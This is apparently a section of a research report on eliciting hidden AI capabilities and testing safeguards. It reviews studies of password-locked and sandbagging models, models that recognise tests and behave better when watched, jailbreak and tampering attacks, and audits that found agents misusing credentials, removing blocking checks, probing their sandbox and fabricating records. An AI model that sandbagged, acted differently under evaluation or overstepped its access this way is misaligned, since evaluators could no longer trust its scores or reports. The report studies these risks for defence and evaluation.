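In the experiments so far, nobody knew the best score a model could reach, so a better procedure might always have raised it. Researchers can get around this by planting an ability themselves. They train a model to do well on a task only under a condition they know, such as a password in the prompt, and to do worse otherwise. Then they try to recover the ability without the password. Because they know how well the model does with it, they can calculate how much of the elicitation gap a method closes:

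recovery = (S_after − S_locked) / (S_password − S_locked)

S_locked is the score without the password, S_password is the score with it, and S_after is the score without it after the testers apply their method. If a model scores 20% without the password, 60% with it and 50% without it after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning recovered 75% of the hidden ability. Experiments like this can supply the success rates needed for Kaur's calculation.

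### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design. Its main models, with about 7 billion parameters, answered like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained the password. The hidden abilities were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Greenblatt and colleagues count an ability as the model's own only if a prompt can bring it out without supplying the skill.

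Fine-tuning required very few demonstrations of correct solutions. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. Demonstrations from one field usually restored the ability in other fields, even when each field had its own password.

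Fine-tuning did not fully recover the hidden abilities when the demonstrations were poor or hard for the model to imitate. On explaining mistakes in code, the fine-tuned model never matched its score with the password, regardless of the number of demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama-7B, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often fell far short of their hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which was fine-tuned for those tests on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise with a model more capable than every available source of demonstrations.

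Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward because it was imitating a very weak model.

### AISI's auditing game

Unlike researchers who have planted an ability in a model, an evaluator with a new model does not know where to look for a hidden one. The model may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, whether by its own choice or because someone trained or told it to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of whom worked at AISI, tested whether evaluators could detect this. One team prepared five models, and a second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks.

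Two of the models, both modified versions of Llama-3.3-70B, were sandbagging. One, Cedar, underperformed on most of the tasks, which included science questions, programming and hacking challenges. The other, Oak, underperformed only on the hacking challenges. The remaining three models were harmless, though two had odd habits meant to mislead the evaluators.

In the first phase, the evaluators had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and cleared only Cedar, which was a sandbagger. They wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but they probably exaggerated their confidence because the rules rewarded confident answers.

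Cedar's mistakes looked natural because they resembled those of a real, weaker model. Mahran's result on imitation covers the ideal case, in which a model copies a weaker one perfectly and leaves nothing in its answers to detect. The evaluators were also suspicious of a harmless model, which was the small reference model they had been given, padded to look larger. They expected it to be more capable than it was, so they mistook its genuine failures for deliberate ones.

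Psychologists use forced-choice tests to catch patients who fake memory loss. Someone who does not know the answers scores at about chance, so a much lower score shows that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, someone guessing would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring 10 or lower. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied the idea to small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks the second option will score about 25% if the right answers are evenly spread across the positions, the same as a model that cannot answer the questions.

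The evaluators then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could train the models on up to 16 solved examples per task. They correctly identified Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but still got three of the five wrong. They had no time to train Oak on a hacking challenge. Taylor and colleagues did this after the game, and training on one solved example raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

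| Method | Cedar | Oak | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicious failures | Many false alarms |
| Trying other prompts | Small gains | 8 points on hacking | Gains of similar size |
| Deception probes | Raised on many tasks | No useful signal | Some false alarms |
| Training on one example of the same task | Full recovery | 35 points on hacking | About 10 points on some tasks |
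| Training on one example of a different task | Large gains on most tasks | Almost none on hacking | 10 points in one case |
| Training the model not to refuse | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Deception probes are simple classifiers that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. They were right about Cedar, but the evaluators did not trust them enough to act on the results. That caution may have been sensible. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work in which probes performed better on some models than others and carried over poorly to other kinds of deception.

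Taylor and colleagues also added random noise to the models' weights, hoping to disrupt whatever held performance down. On average, the best score with noise was 9% higher than the original on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% higher on the others. That difference is too small to identify a sandbagging model reliably.

Training against refusals unexpectedly failed. Taylor and colleagues cite several studies in which it did recover password-locked abilities, including *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues. That study also recovered them by fine-tuning on a few examples, which also worked in the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues suggest that earlier studies often trained against refusals on tasks much closer to the tested ones.

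Evaluators can estimate the upper limit of what models can do on a task by training every model on it and using the scores after training, without finding out whether any model is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes this use of elicitation, in which a modified model serves as a proxy for how an untrusted one might behave after release.

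The game is too small to show how reliably one solved example recovers a hidden ability. It worked on both sandbaggers, but two successes out of two are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 22%. Both models also came from the same original model, and their tasks had clear right answers. People may be unable to write a good demonstration for open-ended work such as research.

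### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning on solved examples and reinforcement learning may both teach a model an ability instead of revealing one it already had. A score that depends on new learning overstates what people could get from the model through a chat window alone. It could also lead evaluators to wrongly conclude that the model was sandbagging.

With a planted ability, the score with the password helps to distinguish the two. Oak scored 13 points higher on the hacking challenges with its password, and 35 points higher after training on one example. That is a recovery of about 270% by the formula above, so the training must have done more than remove the planted concealment. It may have taught Oak something, or drawn out an ability that the password did not unlock. Cedar also always ended above its score with the password.

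Evaluators can also give the same training to models that are not hiding abilities. In the auditing game, one solved example raised a harmless model's score on science questions by 10 points, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks, so a gain of that size is poor evidence of sandbagging. On noughts and crosses, most models reached almost 100% after one example, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could win by copying the demonstrated game. Cedar's gains were more convincing evidence because they were large, and greatest on the tasks where it had been holding back most.

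Another control is to train on material that could not have taught the skill. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on Llama-7B's solutions and the models then did better than Llama-7B, the extra ability could not have come from copying. They also trained locked models on answers from the weak model that those models were already imitating, and scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks.

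*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to keep quiet about flaws in computer code. In several of these models, fine-tuning on ordinary conversations unrelated to code flaws was enough to weaken the concealment. The models could not have learned to find the flaws from those conversations, so they must already have had the ability.

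An evaluator with a new commercial model has no password, and usually no copy of the model that she can be sure shows its full abilities. She can still compare the effect of small and unrelated training sets with that of a large, relevant one. Greenblatt and colleagues note that when developers have used ordinary safety training to suppress an ability, it is often unclear whether fine-tuning reveals a hidden ability or teaches it again.

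### Whether planted concealment resembles the real thing

Planted concealment may be shallower than concealment that arises on its own. Researchers usually add it at the end of training with a short round of fine-tuning, and another short round may undo it. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models, with 18 million parameters, on an invented task and locked some of them from the start of training. These needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, though still not much. The result may not hold for large models.

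Greenblatt and colleagues had also specifically trained their models to do the hidden task well, so bringing the skill back may have taken little effort. An ability that a model picked up incidentally, from a few documents among billions, might take more work to find.

In other respects, planted concealment may be harder to detect than concealment that arises naturally. Cedar and Oak were trained directly when to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that had to work out for itself which tests to fail, and by how much, might reveal this in its written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think that, without special training, the models of 2025 probably could not have reliably sandbagged undetected, but the researchers could not offer strong assurance of this.

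Unlike a password-locked model, a model with aims of its own might resist elicitation. It could avoid ever producing a good answer during reinforcement learning, so there would be no good answers to reward. A 2026 study by Ryd and colleagues, described in The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*, examined this problem. One team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers when instructed to, and it did so in up to 90% of cases. The other team had to restore its performance in mathematics, science and programming with the help of weaker models.

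Reinforcement learning on its own almost always failed. Either the model never tried a correct answer, or it learned to write wrong answers that fooled the weaker model judging them. Fine-tuning on ten verified answers recovered between 83% and 99% of full performance. Without verified answers, fine-tuning on a weak model's solutions and then applying reinforcement learning recovered between 88% and 99%, even when the weak model was Llama 3.1-8B. The fine-tuning got the model to attempt correct answers again, which reinforcement learning could then reward.

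Finke and colleagues argue that successes like these prove little if the planted concealment was easy to break. If a few prompts are enough to bring out the hidden ability, the model was a weak test, and the method may fail on one where the ability is better hidden. Failing to recover an ability is also uninformative about the method if the model has really lost it. A useful test therefore needs a model whose ability is intact but hard to elicit.

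Finke and colleagues built a model that reports code security flaws a weaker overseer would also find and withholds those the overseer would probably miss. The withheld flaw often appeared in the model's private reasoning, which the testers could not see, so the researchers knew that the ability was still there. The model resisted ten rounds of persistent prompting much better than earlier models built to hide abilities. It also resisted some forms of fine-tuning, but the researchers rate its resistance to training as only partial and do not claim that it would withstand new methods.

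This result makes it less reassuring that one or two demonstrations worked in earlier studies. It does not show that ordinary training produces behavior this resistant, because Finke and colleagues prepared their model against several of the methods they then tested. Their setup fairly represents a developer or attacker who wants to deceive evaluators. Their model also withholds work from someone who relies on it, whereas the older studies mostly examined models that do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

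### Abilities that form before ordinary prompts reveal them

Abilities can also be hidden unintentionally. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. To succeed, a model had to treat size and colour as separate properties that it could combine freely.

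At intervals during training, the researchers tested the model in three ways. They gave it an ordinary request, then an exaggerated one that asked for a stronger blue than any in the training data. They also changed the model's internal representation of the request by adding the part that stood for "blue" or "small". The exaggerated request and the internal change worked from about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. The ordinary request worked from about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others.

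Someone who tested one of these models with ordinary requests at 7,000 training steps would have concluded that it could not combine the two properties. In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, ordinary requests for a woman wearing a hat still failed after 2 million steps, although changes to the model's internal representation could produce such an image.

Neither of the unusual methods worked before about 6,000 steps. Two different methods that begin to succeed at the same point are better evidence of when an ability appears than either would be alone. Similarly, failures with several different methods are better evidence that a model lacks an ability than many failures with one method. But another method could still have worked earlier. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that their main results come from very simple artificial images. Their claim that generative models in general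 acquire abilities in this way is a hypothesis.

### Models that recognise tests

Training on the task is the most reliable way to recover a planted ability, but it may fail if a model can tell training from real use. The model could answer correctly during training, leaving nothing to correct, and then go back to underperforming. Ryd and colleagues tested this by giving their model clues about whether it was in training or real use. With the weakest supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science, according to The Decoder.

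Commercial models recognise some tests. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic said in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Anthropic also said that a model could temporarily lower its performance on tests of dangerous abilities, on human instructions or by its own choice. The company plans to make its tests more realistic and to keep relying on evidence that does not depend on how realistic they are, such as monitoring models in use.

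Alexa Pan's *Notes on Evaluation Awareness in Recent Anthropic System Cards* compares several system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes with its models. In one set of automated audits, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test less than 2% of the time. In AISI's tests, it did so 21.3% of the time, compared with 17% for Claude Mythos Preview and 0% for Opus 4.6. The AISI tests may have been less realistic.

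A model does not always write down what it has recognised. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during audits and found signs that it had recognised a test in 7.6% of its turns. In most of those turns, the model did not say so. The figure for real use inside the company was about 0.3%. Pan is unsure how far to trust such measurements, because the methods sometimes gave conflicting results. She also notes that Anthropic published no equivalent figure for Opus 4.7.

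To see whether recognition changes behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with it. Misbehaviour in the audits then became more common:

| Model | Normal | With recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Pan objects to how Anthropic used these figures, because the company compared new models with recognition suppressed to older models without suppression. Opus 4.6 looked better than Opus 4.5 under normal conditions (8% against about 12%), but the two were nearly equal when recognition was suppressed (17.5% and 18%). Suppression was also incomplete. In one very unrealistic test, Opus 4.6 still showed internal signs of recognition in 62% of cases, down from 98%.

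These figures all concern propensity. They show that some models behave somewhat better when they recognise a test, but not that any of them hid an ability. To sandbag, a model would need to recognise the test, have a reason to underperform, and have the skill to do so convincingly.

Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task itself would guard against some of this, but developers have often left it out. A commenter on *AI companies should be safety testing the most capable*, who had helped start work on such tests in 2022, wrote almost three years later that task-specific fine-tuning was "still not the norm". This was one person's reaction to a chart of company practice, and companies may have changed since. If a developer has only prompted its model, the auditing game gives little reason to trust that a low score reflects what the model can do.

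## Adversarial probing: what a determined search finds and misses

Adversarial probing is a search for inputs or modifications that produce behaviour ordinary tests do not show. When people do the searching, it is called red teaming. They usually look for something the developer has tried to prevent, such as help with a weapon.

If a search finds nothing, either the model lacks the ability, or it has the ability and its safeguards held. Safeguards are measures that keep users from getting harmful help the model could give. A model with the ability becomes dangerous as soon as someone defeats its safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore lists claims about capabilities separately from claims about safeguards.

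A tester can distinguish a capability the model lacks from one its safeguards block by first testing a helpful-only version with every filter switched off. If that version scores low after thorough elicitation, the safeguards have little to block. If it scores high, she can then attack the safeguards, but failing to get past them shows only that they withstood her search.

A successful attack can also leave it unclear what a model can do. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that modify models, mainly measures harm with a score from 0 to 1, based on how far an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. A detailed and convincing recipe that does not work could score well, so an attacker could defeat the safeguards without showing that the model can provide one that works.

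### What single questions and fixed tests miss

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than its specific capabilities. Such an evaluation tests whether the model did the right thing with a given input. A good score is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

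In passages Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic also warns against testing with single questions. People extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may give a bad answer by the fifth. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details, but a refusal rate does not show whether the model's other answers gave those details away.

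OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three kinds of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. Fixed tests make it easy to compare successive models, but they cover only known problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

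A fixed test can also exaggerate a problem. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

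The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved their scores substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and the study measured what models tend to do, so it provides little evidence about the limits of what they can do. It does show that a tester cannot assume a fixed test errs on the side of caution.

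### Searching for an input that works

The methods of adversarial probing differ in the access they need and in what an empty result supports:

| Method | Access needed | What an empty result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming | The product, sometimes with information about its design | Experts of that skill did not get through in the time they had |
| Automated search over prompts | Many queries and, for some methods, the weights | That search did not find a working prompt within its budget |
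| Disturbing internal activations | The weights | Disturbances of that kind and size did not bring out the behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | The weights or a fine-tuning service | That amount and kind of training did not bring out the behaviour |

Experts can combine methods that look harmless separately. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. A team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. The team later combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. This was a test of the product's security safeguards, not of the model's abilities.

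Developers can also invite the public to search for vulnerabilities. OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for new ones in two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, objects that it was unclear which vulnerabilities were already known. A contest like this produces a list of successes, and if nobody records how many people tried and failed to elicit a particular harm, its absence from the list is hard to interpret.

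Automated search replaces some of the experts' work with computation. Some programs use the model's weights to work out which changes to a prompt would make the harmful output more likely. Others use a second language model to propose prompts and revise them based on the replies.

Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* describes STING, an automated attacker from the Swiss university EPFL. STING splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless, and adapts them as the conversation goes on. The researchers ran it on 176 harmful scenarios against agents built on several leading models. For some models, agents completed about twice as many harmful tasks as in existing single-question tests, so those tests had missed about half of the harmful tasks that STING could get the agents to complete. Completion rates were similar across all seven languages tested, although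 the researchers had expected attacks to be easier in less common languages.

OpenAI's adversarial auditing gives AI agents a large amount of computation to search for failures. According to Infobae, the auditors found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricated records. These findings prove that the behaviour can occur. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often the problems arise in real use. A result of no failures depends on the same factors.

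### What hours of effort measure

Testers can describe the strength of safeguards by how long experts needed to defeat them. Suppose a team finds ways through at a steady rate, one every 40 hours on average. A 20-hour test would find nothing 61% of the time. By the same arithmetic as for failed trials, a 100-hour test that finds nothing shows, at 95% confidence, only that the average time between finds is at least about 33 hours.

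Attackers can divide the work among many people. If 200 people each spend three hours on the system, they put in 600 hours. Even if they work at a tenth of the experts' speed, there is a 78% chance that at least one succeeds. That person can then publish the method, and the next user may need only a few minutes to copy it.

Hours of effort therefore measure how long a first success takes. Making it take longer is worthwhile because it deters casual users and gives a developer more time to notice an attack and close the account. A developer who hosts the model can also fix a weakness after someone reports it, which is impossible for copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. But an attack that takes 40 hours instead of four is still possible, and better automated search could shorten it again. The number of hours also doesn't measure whether the model would be any help once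 the safeguards were gone.

Safeguards remain weak by this standard in at least one important field. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write in the 2026 edition of the *Singapore Consensus* that models now surpass PhD-level experts on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently circumvent the models' safeguards.

### Attacks that modify the model

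Someone with the weights can change the model directly, which often takes less effort than searching for a prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such attacks could predict how well a model would resist prompts that nobody has invented yet. The idea comes from engineering, where builders test a structure under heavier loads than it will carry in use. A tester could similarly have more control over the model than its users will have.

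They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and tried to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They used eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to erase chosen knowledge and leave the rest intact. They saved eight versions of the model during training with each method and added one published model, for a total of 65. To measure the remaining knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Random guessing would get about 25% of the questions right.

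They then attacked every version in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. Of the six that modified the model, two disturbed its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), one deleted the 15% of its weights that mattered least, and three fine-tuned it. One fine-tuning attack used unrelated Wikipedia text. The other two used biology papers, with one changing all of the weights and the other changing only a small added set. Each attack had to work across many questions, so it could not succeed by forcing one particular answer.

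The table gives the scores for the best version from each method. The last column is a separate rating of the model's conversation before any attack.

| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio score | After best prompt attack | After best modification | Conversation rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
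| Random misdirection with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| Pull back and project | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Representation rerouting looks almost perfect when tested only with prompts. The best of five prompt attacks raised the model's score by two points, but modifying the model raised it by 40. Tamper attack resistance was the only method that held up well against modification, and models trained with it could barely hold a conversation.

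The fine-tuning probably uncovered knowledge instead of teaching it. In one attack, Che and colleagues adjusted the weights just once, using 64 examples from biology papers chosen to contain nothing hazardous, and the score rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. A model could hardly learn so much hazardous biology from one step on harmless papers, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning, and the low scores before the attack had measured how well the training hid it.

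Modification also took little compute. The fine-tuning attacks generally needed 1 to 16 training steps, although the listed settings include runs of 25 and 50 steps. The most compute-intensive prompt search ran the model up to 25,600 times.

### Whether fine-tuning gives a ceiling for prompts

On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. Che and colleagues then tried a stricter test, in which team members affiliated with AISI ran a prompt attack hidden from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 versions.

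They therefore describe fine-tuning as a conservative estimate of what unforeseen prompts can achieve, and the result supports this for these models. The estimate is useful because a developer can fine-tune a model before release, when nobody knows which prompts people will discover.

However, it does not establish a bound. The number of exceptions rose from one to five when the attack was new to most of the team, which is the case most like the future. Even if the 65 versions were independent, five exceptions would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 15%. The versions are far from independent, because they all come from one model and mostly from eight training runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

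The original model in the table, in which nobody had suppressed any knowledge, is another exception. A prompt raised its score to 75%, slightly above the 71% that the best modification reached. Fine-tuning may give a good estimate of the most that prompts can achieve when the main obstacle is a thin layer of training that hides an ability, but a worse one when the prompt has to help the model use knowledge it already shows.

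Results on one set of questions also may not carry over to another. Success in modifying a model to answer WMDP-Bio questions did not strongly predict its results on a different biology evaluation from AISI. Someone who holds the weights can train the model far more than Che and colleagues did, so the best score they report is only a lower bound on what that person could reach.

The other attacks were more useful for predicting the success of prompt attacks than for setting an upper limit on it. The results of disturbing the activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia all correlated with that success. Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation across all 11 attacks, which suggests that different attacks exploit related weaknesses. When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst result from prompts, letting the four include attacks that modify the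 model raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

They repeated the experiment with nine published variants of the same Llama model, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation. Here the model's knowledge was never in doubt, so the attacks tested only whether it would comply.

Anyone who modifies a model also has to check that it still works. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals but also damage its reasoning, and a low score afterwards is then weak evidence of what the original model could do. *TamperBench* therefore runs tests of general knowledge, mathematics, biology and programming alongside its tests of harm. When scores on its main knowledge benchmark fell by at least 10%, scores on four other ability benchmarks also fell by that much in 79% to 89% of cases.

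### Forecasting the worst request from a sample

Testers can estimate how bad the worst of millions of untried inputs is likely to be, without searching for it as an attacker would. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this using the probability that each request in a sample will produce a particular harmful output. Testers can calculate this from the probabilities the model gives to each token, so they don't have to wait for the output to appear. Complete outputs tend to have very small probabilities, so some of the experiments use the probability of revealing keywords.

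The forecast comes from the riskiest requests in the sample. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the chance of rare floods, shows that the far ends of many distributions have similar shapes. With a suitable measure of risk, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as that score rises. Testers fit the line to the highest scores and extend it to make forecasts for larger numbers of requests.

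Suppose a tester samples 1,000 requests and scores each by −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability of the harmful output. One request in ten has a p above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁴. On this scale, a straight line means that the exponent halves with every hundredfold increase in the number of requests:

| Share of requests | Probability of harmful output at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁸ |
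| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻² |
| 1 in 10 million (forecast) | 10⁻¹ |

If the tester had collected one answer to each of her 1,000 requests, she would almost certainly have seen nothing harmful. The forecast shows that a product with 10 million requests will probably receive one that the model answers with the harmful output about a tenth of the time.

The study tested its forecasts only on behaviour too rare to expect in the original sample. From a sample of m requests, it forecast how often requests would cross a risk threshold that fewer than one in m crossed. It reports that the forecasts were effective in every setting. Forecasts from a log-normal curve, a common alternative for skewed data, moderately underestimated how risky the riskiest requests were, and so underestimated the frequency of dangerous ones by a very large factor. The forecast therefore depends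 heavily on the shape of the tail, where the sample contains very little data. If the line bends beyond the last observed request, the forecast will be wrong, and there would be no way to tell from the sample.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sets out the assumption behind such forecasts. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n future requests exceeds τ is

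1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The formula treats every future request as an independent draw from the same distribution as the sample.

This assumption is fair for the broadband company's customers, who will keep asking about bills and routers. It fails for an attacker, whose prompts are not random draws. It can also fail for ordinary traffic after someone publishes a working attack and thousands of people copy it. Testers could sample from known attacks instead, but the forecast would then cover only new attacks of a similar kind. Sampling well beyond the usual number of requests is still clearly better than reporting zero failures, as long as the developer states which kind of traffic the forecast covers.

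### Combining models that pass their tests separately

All of these methods probe one model or product at a time. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that this is inadequate, because an adversary can split a harmful task between models. The adversary gives the parts that are hard but look harmless to a strong model with good safeguards, and the parts that are easy but openly malicious to a weaker model with poor safeguards.

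Suppose a task has a hard part and a malicious part. The strong model completes the hard part 90% of the time but always refuses the malicious part, so it never finishes the task. The weak model completes the malicious part 80% of the time and the hard part 5% of the time, so it finishes the task 4% of the time. If the strong model does the hard part and the weak model does the malicious part, they finish the task 72% of the time. Tested separately, both models could pass a safety test that allows a completion rate of up to 5%.

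Jones and colleagues found this pattern in experiments on vulnerable code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets. Combining two models produced each of the four at a much higher rate than using either model alone. The models date from 2024, so we can infer little about current systems from the rates, but the method works whenever a capable model will do the harmless parts.

Better safeguards on the strong model, such as a filter on its answers, would not necessarily help, because the model produces only ordinary programming or writing and nothing malicious. Testing the model on the hard parts of the task would be more informative, if the testers guessed how an adversary would divide it.

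The weaker model also keeps improving. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones on common benchmarks, depending on the ability. An elicitation budget therefore has to include the other models a person can use, and a ceiling measured with this year's helper models could be too low next year.

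## Trials with human users: measuring uplift

People using AI models can score higher or lower than a model working alone, so a model's own score is not enough to show what people can do with its help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult written and coding problems, and some worked on a single problem for up to 13 hours. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with access to several leading models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. A few participants had found the exam's questions online, which may explain part of their lead. On a test of molecular biology, novices using models scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%.

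### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. If p₁ is their success rate with the model and p₀ their success rate without it, researchers can express uplift in two ways:

difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ / p₀

Suppose 1 novice in 1,000 completes a dangerous task without a model and 3 in 1,000 complete it with one. The ratio of the success rates is 3, but the difference is 0.2 percentage points. On an easier task, a model might raise the success rate from 50% to 60%, a ratio of 1.2 and a difference of 10 points. The number of extra successes is the difference multiplied by the number of people who try, so the model adds 2 successes per 1,000 people on the hard task and 100 on the easy one. The ratio is also undefined if nobody in the comparison group succeeds, which can easily happen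 in a small trial of a hard task.

Some studies report an odds ratio, which readers can mistake for a ratio of success rates. Zhang and colleagues' abstract describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. A model that misleads its users would produce a negative difference and a ratio below 1.

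The comparison group should have everything its members would have if the model did not exist, including the internet, and the same time, equipment and instructions as the group with the model. Without the internet, the comparison group would do worse than people without the model normally would, and the uplift would look too large. Giving both groups something that the model would have supplied would make the uplift look too small. In one of Zhang and colleagues' virology tasks, all participants received the published paper on which the task was based. Participants scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, perhaps because nobody needed help finding the paper.

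The right comparison also depends on the question. A developer who wants to know how much releasing a model would add to the risk should compare it with the models already available. Someone who wants to know how much all these models have changed what novices can do needs a control group without access to any model.

### Teams, written plans and small groups

Mouton, Lucas and Guest ran an early trial for RAND, an American research organisation, and reported it in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). According to RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), teams of experts played malicious groups and planned a hypothetical biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. All the teams had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours.

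The plans made with a model were slightly less viable than the others, and no team produced a workable plan, as DailyAI reported. The difference was far from significant (p = 0.64), so chance alone would often produce one at least as large. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". But the trial had only 15 groups of three, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, so one unusually able team could have shifted an average considerably. Walsh thought that neither this trial nor another recent one was conclusive. Mouton said that the result did not rule out help from later models.

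Developers have run trials of similar size or smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares published studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It lists a 2024 trial in which Anthropic divided 30 experts into three groups and found no significant uplift from Claude 3. In 2025, Anthropic found no evidence of uplift in a laboratory trial with eight people. In another laboratory pilot that year, with five people in each group, the group with AI tended to do better.

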